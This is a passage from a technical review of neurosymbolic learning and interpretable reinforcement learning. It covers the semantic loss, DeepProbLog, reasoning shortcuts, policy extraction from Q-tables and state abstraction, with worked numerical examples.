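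Xu and colleagues tested the exactly-one constraint on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with labels for only 100 of the training images. An ordinary network classified 78.46% of the test images correctly. With the semantic loss, which also applies to unlabelled images, the network reached 98.38%. With a simpler penalty on uncertain predictions, it reached 96.27%, so most of the gain did not depend on the logical formulation. When every training image was labelled, the semantic loss made almost no difference.

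Its advantage is clearer with more complicated constraints. In another experiment, the network had to find the shortest path through a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing, giving a yes or no for each connection. The share of outputs that formed a valid path rose from 6.99% to 69.89%, and the share that were entirely correct rose from 5.62% to 28.51%. Accuracy on individual connections fell slightly, from 85.91% to 83.14%. About three in ten outputs still broke the rule, because a penalty makes violations rarer but does not prevent them entirely.

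The amount of computation needed depends on the constraint. The full grid has 24 connections and so more than 16 million possible outputs, too many to check at every training step. Xu and colleagues instead compile the constraint into a circuit of additions and multiplications. The time to compute the loss then grows in proportion to the circuit's size. For some constraints, however, exact compilation is itself a hard problem.

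The semantic loss also works only with propositional logic. Logic Tensor Networks accept first-order sentences by using fuzzy degrees of truth. As *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) explains, each predicate is a neural network with an output between 0 and 1, and a kind of average replaces each quantifier. For "all", with degrees of truth u₁ to uₙ, the formula is

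1 − [ ((1 − u₁)ᵖ + … + (1 − uₙ)ᵖ) / n ]^(1/p)

If the sentence HasKey(s) → Right(s) is true to degrees 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 in three states and p is 2, its combined truth over those states is 0.59. The ordinary average is 0.7, and a larger p moves the result towards the lowest degree, 0.3. According to *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), the loss is 1 minus the combined truth of all the sentences, and it depends on p and the choice of fuzzy operators.

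Logically equivalent sentences can also get different fuzzy truth values. With the product operators, which *NeuPSL* (2022) describes as a common choice, "A and B" has degree ab, "not A" has 1 − a, and "A or B" has a + b − ab. For the outputs 0.8 and 0.3, "left or right, and not both" comes to 0.86 × 0.76 = 0.65, while the equivalent "left and not right, or right and not left" comes to 0.59. The semantic loss is the same for both, because it depends only on which interpretations satisfy the sentence. Xu and colleagues had this problem when they tried fuzzy logic on the digits. One reasonable formulation of the exactly-one constraint always had the value 1, so the network could learn nothing from it.

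### Running a logic program on the network's outputs

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) keeps the logic outside the network and uses it both during and after training. It builds on ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities. Its main example adds two handwritten digits. A neural network estimates which digit each image shows, and a one-line rule states that the answer is the sum of the two digits. Each pair of training images is labelled only with the sum.

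To answer a query, DeepProbLog collects the relevant instances of the rules, rewrites them as a propositional formula, compiles the formula into a circuit and evaluates it. Suppose the task is to add the digits shown in two images, and each digit is 0 or 1. The network gives a probability of 0.8 that the first image shows a 1 and 0.3 that the second does. The sum is 1 if exactly one image shows a 1, which has probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If the correct sum is 1, the training loss is −ln 0.62 ≈ 0.478. The circuit also provides the gradients needed to train the network, so a label for the sum improves the recognition of digits.

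Unlike the semantic loss, DeepProbLog guarantees that, after training, answers that contradict the program have probability zero. When adding two digits, if the network classifies them as 3 and 5 with probability one, the system can only answer 8. Rules that block unsafe actions at run time rely on the same principle. The guarantee does not cover perception, so if the network misclassifies the 3 as an 8, the system will answer 13.

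Because the rule for addition is separate, the trained digit network also works for numbers with several digits without further training. However, inference can require much more computation as digits are added. Two two-digit numbers have 10,000 possible combinations of digits, and each further image multiplies that by ten. Compilation often avoids going through them one by one, but exact inference remains intractable in general.

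### Building logic into the architecture

A controller's design can enforce some constraints without a penalty or a program. If a controller always picks the action with the highest output, it chooses exactly one action whatever its weights are. d'Avila Garcez and Odense call this a hard encoding and give the softmax layer, a standard last layer for classification, as an example. This is the simplest way to guarantee the exactly-one rule in the corridor.

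Logical Neural Networks, developed at IBM Research, extend the idea to "and", "or" and "not". *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* (Graf and Emami, 2024) describes how they work. Values of at least α count as true, and values of at most 1 − α count as false. A neuron represents "and" if its weights make the output false when any input is false and true when all inputs are true.

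For example, let α be 0.9, and let a sigmoid neuron have a bias of −14.5 and two inputs, each with a weight of 10. If both inputs are barely true, at 0.9, the total is 3.5 and the output is 0.97. If one input is at 0.1 and the other at 1, the total is −3.5 and the output is 0.03. Training may change the weights as long as both conditions hold, so the neuron remains an "and".

Training can also simplify a rule. An engineer writes a template with extra conditions, and the network learns to ignore some of them by reducing their weights to zero. In Graf and Emami's simulation of a cooling system, the template "if it is hot and Fake, turn on the air conditioning", where Fake had random truth values, became "if it is hot, turn on the air conditioning". To drop an input, training has to relax the constraint that any false input makes the output false. The architecture guarantees that the result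 consists of logical connectives, but not that the rule is correct. Someone must also supply the template and the predicates, such as Graf and Emami's "cold", which they defined by a temperature threshold.

| Method | When the logic acts | Guaranteed after training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set weights | before training | nothing | writing rules that match the inputs |
| Semantic loss | during training | nothing, though violations become rarer | compiling the constraint |
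| Logic Tensor Networks | during training | nothing, though violations become rarer | choosing and tuning the fuzzy operators |
| DeepProbLog | during training and use | answers follow from the program and the network's outputs | exact inference |
| Logical Neural Networks | during training and use | units act as connectives while their weights meet the conditions | writing templates and constraining the weights |

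### The trade-off between learning and readability

Graf and Emami found that the properties that make a rule easy to learn also make it hard to read. A readable rule, such as "if the temperature is above 20 degrees, cool", has a sharp boundary, but training needs a function with a usable slope. A common compromise is σ(γ(x − c)), where x is the temperature, c is the threshold and γ sets the sharpness.

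At 21 degrees with a threshold of 20, a γ of 1 gives 0.73, which is not a clear decision. A γ of 10 gives 0.99995, but the effect of moving the threshold is then more than 400 times smaller, so training gets almost no information about where the threshold should be.

Graf and Emami tested the consequences on a simulated house where electricity cost ten times as much between noon and 6 pm. They compared three controllers:

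- a hand-written rule with three cases, which cooled the house before the expensive hours and used two price variables
- a differentiable decision tree, which has smooth boundaries like the one above at its branches and used four variables
- an ordinary deep reinforcement learning network with 26 variables

They trained or tuned all three on June data and tested them on other months too. The hand-written rule did best overall but did badly in cool months because it cooled the house unnecessarily. The deep network did no better than the tree. Graf and Emami concede that the problem was probably too simple to show what learning can add.

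They also started some trees from the hand-written rule, a modern form of strong encoding. The best of these matched the rule's cost in June and generally stayed close enough to the rule that their weights could be rounded to give a readable tree. But with large learning rates or much exploration, the trees quickly moved away from the rule during training and lost its advantage. Trees that started from random weights did not become readable.

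The Logical Neural Networks did better on this point, with weights that almost always ended at 0 or 1. In one experiment, Graf and Emami began with smooth functions and sharpened them after each episode, which eased the conflict. But these were toy problems, built so that the best solution was a short logical rule. It is still unknown whether the same would happen with noisy data and no such rule.

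### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can satisfy all of the rules and still get the concepts wrong. The simplest case is an implication. Suppose a corridor network recognises the key in camera images, and its main training signal is the rule K → R, "with the key, go right". If K and R each have probability 0.5, the rule holds with probability 0.75. A small decrease in the probability of K raises that figure exactly as much as an equal increase in the probability of R. A network that never reports a key satisfies the rule perfectly. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) calls this a constraint satisfaction shortcut and describes it as a particular danger when there are few labels.

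The more troubling kind also gives correct answers. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training data as well as possible but differs from the true concepts. One of their tasks is to predict the parity of three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The system knows the rule for parity and sees the correct parity for every input, but has to learn the individual bits. It could learn to flip the first two:

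| True bits | Learned bits | Parity of true bits | Parity of learned bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 111 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 010 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 001 | 1 | 1 |

The system gets the parity right for every input, even though it always gets the first two bits wrong. More data cannot help, because the table already contains every possible input. Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting the mappings that produce perfect answers. Each of the eight inputs can map to any of the four bit patterns with the same parity, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 such mappings, and only one of them gets every bit right.

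To see how often this happens, they trained 30 nearly optimal systems of each type on this task and another 30 on adding pairs of handwritten digits, again with every combination of digits in the training data. On parity, all of the systems learned shortcuts, whether they used DeepProbLog, the semantic loss or Logic Tensor Networks. On addition, 96.7%, 82.9% and 100% of them did, respectively.

Marconato and colleagues restricted the architecture so that each learned concept depended only on the corresponding true concept, and the rate of these shortcuts fell to 0% on both tasks for all three methods. They suggest using the same network for every concept as a simple way to do this. For parity, separate networks would still allow four mappings, since flipping any two bits preserves the parity. A shared network must flip all three bits or none, and flipping all three changes the parity, so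 only the correct mapping remains.

This remedy fails when the training data are incomplete. In a harder version of the addition task, the systems were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. They could then exchange even and odd digits and still get the sums right, for instance by classifying 4 and 8 as 5 and 7. Marconato and colleagues measured performance from 0 to 100 with the F₁-score, which combines the share of true cases a system finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. The systems scored between 85.1 and 99.3 for the sums, but at most 0.3 for the digits.

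The researchers then tried three additions to the training: requiring the system to reconstruct the image from its concepts, encouraging it to use all digits equally often, and labelling some of the digits. The scores for recognising digits were:

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
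| equal use of digits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| equal use and digit labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| all three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single addition was enough, and the semantic loss remained below 50 even with all three. Reconstruction is a weak remedy because it only requires different inputs to have different concepts. In the parity task, 576 of the 65,536 mappings satisfy this, including the one in the table. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), DeepProbLog learned the wrong bits with or without a reconstruction term.

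Adding more logic can work better. When Marconato and colleagues trained systems to predict both the sum and the product of two digits, the digit scores were between 98.3 and 99.8, up from about 0 with the sum alone. A sum of 5 could come from 0 and 5, 1 and 4, or 2 and 3, but only 2 and 3 also have a product of 6. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) makes this approach systematic by tracing shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, using a logic solver to list them, and adding constraints until none remain. This works only if someone knows additional true constraints to add.

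Shortcuts also occur in realistic tasks. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog to choose driving actions from real road scenes described by 21 concepts. It scored 71.4 for the actions but 39.4 for the concepts. Labelling the concepts raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. In their example of the danger, a car learns to treat pedestrians as red lights, which is harmless as long as it must stop for both. If the same concepts are reused in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, it will also ignore pedestrians.

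These results further weaken the claim that logic gives a network's values their meaning. The rule for parity was correct and complete, and the data covered every case, but the learned bits still did not mean what their names suggested. Logic narrows down the possible meanings, as the combination of sums and products shows, but singling out the right one also requires labelled concepts, a suitable architecture or further rules.

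### A hybrid and a neural robot controller

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tufts University, compared a hybrid system with purely neural control of a simulated robot arm. The task was a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of blocks one at a time and may never put a larger block on a smaller one. The neural controller was π0, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The hybrid learned symbolic descriptions of the available actions from demonstrations, used a classical planner to find a sequence of actions, and carried out each action with a trained neural network.

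| | Neural | Neural with a correct plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Three blocks | 34.0% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Four blocks, not in the training data | 0% | 0% | 78.0% |
| Energy for training (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |

The hybrid needed only 50 demonstrations of moving single blocks, while the neural controllers learned from 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games. It also used about 80 times less energy in training. But people had labeled the transitions between high-level states in the hybrid's demonstrations, so part of its symbolic structure came from outside the data.

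The results do not show that planning alone explains the hybrid's higher success rate. Duggan and colleagues report that the neural controller failed mostly because it did not grasp or place blocks accurately. Three blocks require seven moves. If each move succeeded independently, the single-move success rates would predict 0.99⁷ = 93% for the hybrid and 0.87⁷ = 38% for the neural controller, close to the measured 95% and 34%. The hybrid also had a separately trained object detector and expressed positions relative to the gripper, which may have made its movements more precise. The exact number of trials is unclear, because 95% of the stated 50 episodes is not a whole number.

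The four-block game is better evidence for symbolic structure. If its moves succeeded or failed independently, the neural controller would succeed in 0.87¹⁵ = 12% of games, but it never succeeded and appeared to repeat the three-block sequence. The version given a correct symbolic plan seemed to do the same, so the plan was of little use to a controller that could not reliably carry out its steps. In the three-block game, the version with a plan also did worse than the one without, which Duggan and colleagues had not expected.

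## What counts as extracting symbolic structure from a table

Extraction may seem unnecessary for a policy stored as a table, since every entry is already in plain view.

### What a visible table leaves unclear

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) takes three notions of interpretability from earlier work on machine learning. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its calculation by hand. It is decomposable if each of its parts, including the inputs, has an intuitive meaning. A learning algorithm is transparent if researchers understand its properties well, such as whether it converges.

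A Q-table with meaningful columns does well by all of these standards. Each entry is an expected discounted reward, Q-learning has a convergence proof, and anyone can simulate the policy by finding the right row and picking the action with the largest number. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes simulatability as the time a person needs to compute a model's output. By that measure, even a huge table is very easy to simulate, because a person can find the right row among 10,000 sorted rows in at most 14 steps by repeatedly halving the range.

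But a row only shows what the agent does in one state. The reader has to check every row to find out whether the agent ever heads for the door without the key, and compare rows to learn which features affect its decisions. This is manageable with six rows, but few people could do it with 500. The rule "with the key go right, otherwise go left" makes the agent's behaviour in the corridor obvious.

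### The task and its measures

An extraction problem consists of a policy π, a vocabulary, a language and a bound ε. The language determines how a description may combine the features and predicates of the vocabulary, for example in lists of if-then rules, in short programs or in decision trees, which ask a question at each branching and give an action at the end of each path. The task is to find a description d that solves

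minimise size(d) subject to J(π) − J(π′) ≤ ε

where π′ is the policy that d describes and J is the expected discounted reward, averaged over the starting states. The difference J(π) − J(π′) is the value loss. Rudin and colleagues give a more general recipe for interpretable machine learning, which is to minimise a loss plus a penalty for models that are hard to interpret.

If the agent is equally likely to start in any of the corridor's six states, the optimal policy earns 7.81 on average. If the vocabulary contains "has the key", a single test describes this policy without loss. If it contains only the cell number, no available policy beats going right everywhere, which earns 4.52. An agent that fetches the key has to go left in cell 2 and later go right there, and a rule about cell numbers cannot express this. Every description in that vocabulary, however long, therefore has a value loss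 of at least 3.29.

Value loss can also be negative if the original policy is not optimal. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a decision tree for the video game MsPacman outperformed a policy trained with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

The size of a description is usually a count, such as the number of nodes in a tree or conditions in a list of rules. Researchers can use these counts to compare two trees, but Kohler and colleagues note in their workshop paper that researchers lack tools for comparing a tree with a program.

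Size also depends on the vocabulary, which can be chosen to hide complexity. If a predicate GoRight is defined as true in exactly those states where the policy goes right, any table with two actions shrinks to one test, but the predicate's definition still contains the whole table. Glanois and colleagues similarly argue that a simple model with complicated, highly engineered features is not decomposable. Researchers can avoid hiding complexity in the vocabulary by fixing it before they see the policy, or by counting the definitions as part of the description.

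A large description can still be easy to apply. A decision tree with 20 tests on every path can have more than a million leaves, yet a person reaches any decision after 20 tests. Path length is therefore a better measure of simulatability than the number of nodes, which better reflects how much there is to read. Measuring human effort directly requires volunteers, so some researchers use a computer's inference time as a substitute.

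### Why agreement misleads

Many studies report agreement, usually calling it "fidelity". *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* defines it as the percentage of states in which the extracted policy and the original choose the same action. Agreement has the advantage of requiring only the two policies, whereas value loss also requires an environment model or a simulator. However, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "fidelity" for a different test, in which researchers remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs.

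If we change one entry of the corridor policy so that the agent goes right in cell 2 without the key, the new policy agrees with the old one in five of six states, or 83%. But an agent without the key now moves from cell 2 to cell 3, where the unchanged entry sends it back, and it repeats this forever. An agent that starts in cell 4 without the key enters the same loop, so the new policy earns nothing from any state without the key. A policy that goes right in every state earns exactly as much, but agrees with the old policy in only 50% of states.

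Changing any other single entry also gives an agreement of 5/6, but the consequences vary widely:

| Changed entry | One-step loss | Starting states that still earn a reward | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3, key | 1.90 | 0 of 6 | 7.81 |
| Cell 2, key | 1.71 | 1 of 6 | 6.14 |
| Cell 1, key | 0.81 | 2 of 6 | 4.64 |
| Cell 2, no key | 1.39 | 3 of 6 | 3.29 |
| Cell 3, no key | 1.25 | 4 of 6 | 2.08 |
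| Cell 4, no key | 0.59 | 5 of 6 | 0.98 |

The one-step loss is the difference between the two Q-values in a row. It gives the cost of making the mistake once and acting optimally afterwards. A fixed policy, however, repeats the mistake whenever the agent returns. From cell 2 without the key, the agent is back after two moves, so the total loss from that state is

1.3851 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 1.3851 / 0.19 = 7.29

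which is everything the state was worth. In general, the value loss from a starting state is the discounted sum of the one-step losses along the path that the extracted policy takes, averaged over the possible paths if the environment is random. If no one-step loss exceeds δ, the value loss is at most δ/(1 − γ). The Q-table is enough to check this bound, but the bound can be very loose. Here it is 13.9, more than the reward at the door.

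*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes VIPER, which trains decision trees to imitate a policy and concentrates on critical states. VIPER measures how critical a state is by subtracting the state's lowest Q-value from its value. With two actions and an optimal policy, this difference is the one-step loss. These weights are more informative than equal weights, but they can still rank states in the wrong order. In the corridor, cell 1 with the key has a smaller weight than cell 2 without it, although a permanent error in cell 1 with the key does more damage.

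Agreement still matters for some purposes. Glanois and colleagues explain that an extracted policy mainly has to perform well if it replaces the original, but has to mimic the original if it explains a controller still in use. An engineer who took the altered policy for a description of the correct one would conclude that the agent never fetches the key. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a term for agreement to the training objective, so that the extracted policy is trained both to perform well and to mimic the original. The added term did not lower the average reward on tasks from the strategy game StarCraft II.

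### Ties and states the agent never visits

The corridor has no ties between actions, but many problems do. In one example, an agent in a 10-by-10 grid can only move right or up and gets a reward for reaching the top right corner. All routes from a given cell to that corner have the same length, so both actions are equally good in the 81 cells outside the top row and the right-hand column. "Go right until the wall, then up" and "go up until the wall, then right" are both optimal, but they agree in only 18 of the 99 non-terminal states.

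Ties can also hide structure. A program that breaks the 81 ties at random can produce 2⁸¹ different optimal tables, and almost all of them look irregular. An extraction method that reproduces such a table exactly will give a long description that mostly records random choices, even though one test is enough to define an optimal policy. A better method starts from the set of best actions in each state and chooses the ones that give the shortest description. In a learned Q-table, small errors turn true ties into apparent preferences, so the method also has to treat nearly equal actions as equal. The bound δ/(1 − γ) limits the resulting loss in value.

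A description can also assign any action to a state the agent never visits without affecting the value loss. For example, an agent that always starts in cell 3 without the key and follows the optimal policy never enters cell 4 until it has the key, so the description may assign either action to cell 4 without the key. But if someone later puts the agent in that cell without the key, "right" will leave it pushing against the wall forever. Milani and colleagues warn of this problem in imitation, since the imitator learns only from the states that the original encountered and may not cope with new ones.

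The original table may be no more reliable in such states. If Q-learning never visited a state, its row still contains the arbitrary starting values. There are many such rows in Taxi, a standard exercise in which a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid picks up a passenger at one of four stops and drives to another. The table has 500 rows, one for each combination of 25 taxi positions, five passenger positions (the four stops and inside the taxi) and four destinations. In 100 of these rows the passenger is already at the destination, so the agent never has to make a decision there, and a fifth of any agreement score over all 500 rows is meaningless.

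### How researchers have posed the problem

Rudin and colleagues list ten challenges for interpretable machine learning, and the last is about reinforcement learning. It consists of three questions:

- "What constraints would lead to an accurate interpretable policy?"
- Which conditions guarantee that some readable policy matches the accuracy of a black box?
- "Can we simplify or interpret the state space?"

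Rudin and colleagues use PIRL to illustrate why it matters whether a good short program exists. PIRL turned neural policies into readable programs but lost some performance. The approximation may have caused the loss, or there may have been no good short program to find. They would like a simple test for whether such a program exists, which researchers could run before developing an algorithm to search for it.

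Challenge 10 is stated for deep reinforcement learning. For a table, we can in principle determine whether a symbolic description exists, because a language with a finite vocabulary has only finitely many descriptions up to a given size, and a computer with the environment model can calculate the value loss of each. If the corridor's vocabulary consists of "has the key" and one predicate for each of the four cells, there are 20 decision trees with a single test, and exactly one of them has no value loss. This search quickly becomes infeasible as the vocabulary and trees grow.

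The surveys treat extraction as one part of a wider field. Milani and colleagues place it among the methods that explain which features lead to an action, and stress that the explanation only approximates the original policy. Besides fidelity and performance, they want to assess how relevant an explanation is to its audience and how much mental effort it demands, but they concede that both are hard to measure. Glanois and colleagues ask whether there is any good metric for comparing how interpretable two models are. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) finds measures such as size and fidelity too limited for policies, and proposes also assessing how robust a policy is to changes in the environment and how well it generalises.

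Kohler and colleagues consider the lack of definitions and a common paradigm the biggest challenge in the field. Their workshop topics include the question "Do all interpretable MDPs have an interpretable solution?" None of these works defines "interpretable tabular reinforcement learning" as a separate problem, so the phrase is best read as describing a special case.

### Most tables have no short description

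Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so it has 6⁵⁰⁰ possible policies, or about 2¹²⁹². A computer can store any written description as a string of bits, and there are fewer than 2ⁿ strings shorter than n bits. So in any given language, at most one policy in 2¹⁰⁰ has a description shorter than 1,192 bits.

A 1,292-bit string takes up only 162 bytes, but nobody could read such a dense code. Readable languages need more space. For example, a decision tree with k leaves whose tests come from a list of 20 yes-or-no features has at most 4ᵏ⁻¹ possible shapes, 20ᵏ⁻¹ choices of tests and 6ᵏ choices of actions. Together, all trees with up to 145 leaves therefore describe fewer than 1% of the policies.

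This also gives one answer to the question about interpretable MDPs. Any table is the only optimal policy of some MDP, such as one where the reward is 1 for the listed action in each state and 0 for any other, and actions do not affect the next state. So an MDP can have perfectly readable state features and still have no short optimal policy. But such an MDP is hardly interpretable as a whole, because describing its rewards takes a list as long as the policy. The more interesting question is what happens when the MDP itself has a short description.

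An MDP that describes states by features can define its transitions and rewards compactly, so that a page of text covers billions of states. In *The Size of MDP Factored Policies* (2002), Paolo Liberatore showed that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, some of these MDPs have no compact optimal policy, even if a policy can be any logic circuit. As the problems grow, their optimal policies grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem's description.

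Every such MDP also has an optimal policy with a very short description, consisting of the MDP and a planning algorithm that solves it and takes the best action. This does not conflict with the point above, because a circuit produces its action in a number of steps no larger than its size, whereas planning may take an astronomical number. Nobody could apply the short description by hand, so a description must be simulatable as well as small.

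### Finding the shortest description

Even if a short description exists, it can be hard to find. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees Is NP-Complete* (1976) that it is NP-complete to find a tree that identifies every object in a given set with as few tests as possible on average, using a given set of yes-or-no tests. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

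This problem is a special case of extraction in which every state requires a different action and size is measured by the average number of tests. Glanois and colleagues similarly compare learning an interpretable policy to program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, which is also known to be NP-hard. These results are about the worst case, so a computer can still find the smallest tree for a small table. They also apply to methods that learn trees directly.

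### Why structured problems may still compress

The counting argument treats all 6⁵⁰⁰ policies alike, but the useful ones come from problems with regularities. A description also has less to get right when actions tie or states are never visited, because it can give any of the tied actions, and any action at all in an unvisited state. In the 10-by-10 grid, only 18 of the 99 states require a particular action.

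Rudin and colleagues make a similar argument with what they call the Rashomon set, all the models whose loss is close to the best. If the set is large, it is more likely to include a simple model. They suggest that something similar could provide the existence test they want for reinforcement learning. When they wrote, however, no measure of the set's size was both universal and easy to calculate.

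Taxi has another regularity. While the passenger is waiting, the best direction depends on the passenger's location and not on the destination. Once the passenger is in the taxi, it depends on the destination instead. If we call the relevant stop the target, the 400 states in which the agent has to act reduce to 96 driving decisions, one for each combination of a target and a cell other than the target, and two rules for picking up and dropping off the passenger at the target. This shorter description depends on the concept of a target, which is not a column in the table.

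## Choosing a vocabulary and compressing the table without loss

One test describes the corridor policy because the table has a column for the key. Suppose a programmer numbers the six states from 1 to 6 and deletes the columns, so that a decision tree can only compare the number with a threshold. If the states with the key have odd numbers and the others have even ones, the best action changes from each number to the next, and the tree needs five tests. If the states with the key are numbered 1, 2 and 3, it needs only one. A random numbering takes three tests on average.

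The cell number alone, as noted earlier, cannot express the policy at all. With the key in the vocabulary, the whole policy is this diagram:

```
         has the key?
          /        \
        yes         no
        /            \
   go right        go left
```

### How a bad vocabulary shows itself

If the Q-table is correct, a program can easily detect whether the vocabulary is missing information. It groups the states that the vocabulary describes identically and checks whether all the states in each group share a best action. If a group has no shared best action, as with cells 2 and 3 when the vocabulary lacks the key, no policy described in that vocabulary can be optimal from every state. If every group has one, a lossless description of the policy exists, but it may be very long.

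A description may be long because the vocabulary suits the policy poorly or because the policy itself is complicated, and the length alone isn't enough to tell which. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from cruise control. The controller keeps a car from hitting the one in front, and its table lists the safe actions (accelerate, brake or stay in neutral) for about 300,000 combinations of the two speeds and the distance. A decision tree that compares one variable at a time with a threshold needs 987 nodes. A tree that uses tests derived from the equations of motion needs only 11 nodes to preserve every safe action.

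Whether a car can still stop in time depends on the speeds and the distance together. Thresholds on single variables can only approximate such a boundary with a staircase, so a tree that repeatedly tests the same variables at nearby values may lack a suitable predicate. Ashok and colleagues found a bug in the original model using the 11-node tree because it was so clear.

Another warning sign is a test whose meaning depends on an arbitrary numbering. If red is 0, blue is 1 and green is 2, no single threshold separates red and green from blue, but another numbering would allow it. Ashok and colleagues describe a program, dtControl 2.0, that handles unordered features by branching on the values themselves and merging the branches of values that behave alike.

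### Where the predicates come from

People usually supply the features. In *TRIPLETREE*, Bewley and Lawry (2021) use observations of an agent's behaviour to build trees that describe the agent. They assume that every state feature has a plain meaning, such as a physical quantity, and acknowledge that this assumption bypasses a challenging stage of the work.

For a policy computed from a written model of the environment, the model's state variables provide a first vocabulary. The easiest predicate to read is a threshold test such as "speed ≤ 4", and only finitely many thresholds are worth trying. A linear test compares a weighted sum of variables with a constant. It can replace many threshold tests, but there are infinitely many possible weights, and half the speed plus a third of the distance may mean nothing to an engineer. dtControl 2.0 therefore lets users set priorities, for instance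 to choose a linear test only if that test separates the actions at least twice as well as a threshold test.

Relations between objects can make a description more general. In the corridor, the relational rule "go towards the key until you have it, then towards the door" still works if the key and the door change places, but "with the key go right" then sends the agent away from the door. The target in Taxi is also a relational concept. Applying a relational rule requires determining which relations hold. They are simple to calculate from a table with named columns, but must be recognised in camera images. According to Yu and colleagues, methods that learn task descriptions from an agent's experience tend to assume detectors that never make mistakes.

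Programs can propose some predicates themselves. In dtControl 2.0, a user can enter a template such as

d + (v₁ − v₂) · c₀ > c₁

where d is the distance, v₁ and v₂ are the speeds, and c₀ and c₁ are unknown constants. The program fits c₀ to the data and tries each value of c₁ that the user has listed. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, go a step further and derive suggestions automatically from the high-level description of the MDP. This helps only if such a description exists. A Q-table with nothing but state numbers provides no material for suggestions.

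In that case, the predicates have to come from how the states behave. In slides on state abstraction, Jong and Stone warn that discovering structure is harder than learning a policy. They suggest discovering it in easy problems and transferring it to hard ones. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, presents a general algorithm for such transfer.

### Merging equivalent states

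A program can also compress a table without any vocabulary by merging states that behave alike. The strictest common criterion is bisimulation, which *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) also calls model-irrelevance abstraction. Two states belong to the same group if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. Because this definition refers to the groups themselves, an algorithm has to find them in steps. It first groups states that have the same rewards, then keeps splitting any group whose members reach some group with different probabilities under the same action.

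In the corridor, cell 3 with the key is the only state where an action earns 10, so it starts in a group of its own. Cell 2 with the key is the only other state that can reach it in one move, so it splits off next. Cell 1 with the key follows, then cell 2 without the key, and finally cells 3 and 4 without the key split from each other. Every state ends up alone because each is a different number of moves from the reward.

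Bisimulation can still remove irrelevant features. If the corridor had a lamp that could be on or off without affecting anything else, the table would have twelve rows, and the algorithm would merge them into six. The merged problem is still an MDP because bisimulation preserves the Markov property, as *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) explains. But exact merging cannot shrink the table when no two situations are exactly alike. This weakness led Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) to study approximate merging in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*.

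Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, set out five criteria for merging states. From strictest to loosest, they give these results in the corridor:

| Criterion | What merged states have in common | Groups in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Model | rewards, and transitions between groups | 6 |
| Q^π | the Q-values of all actions under every policy | 6 |
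| Q\* | the optimal Q-values of all actions | 6 |
| a\* | a best action and its value | 6 |
| π\* | a best action | 2 |

Only the last criterion recovers "with the key go right, otherwise go left". The others preserve values, which differ across all six states. Bewley and Lawry found a similar pattern in a simulation of a vehicle on a straight road, where the value often varied considerably within regions in which the agent's action did not.

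The loosest criterion is safe for extraction, because the policy already exists, but not for computing a policy. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 3 and stop, or move without reward to state A, where the best action is "right" and earns 1. In another state, B, "right" is also best but earns 10. A planner that merges A and B and averages their rewards values both at 5.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving to A then appears to be worth 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95, so the agent gives up the 3 for a reward of 1.

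States can also be alike once their actions are swapped. In a mirror image of the corridor, going left has the effect that going right has in the original. A homomorphism between MDPs can match such states and actions. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, built a theory of minimising MDPs on this idea, starting from methods for minimising finite automata.

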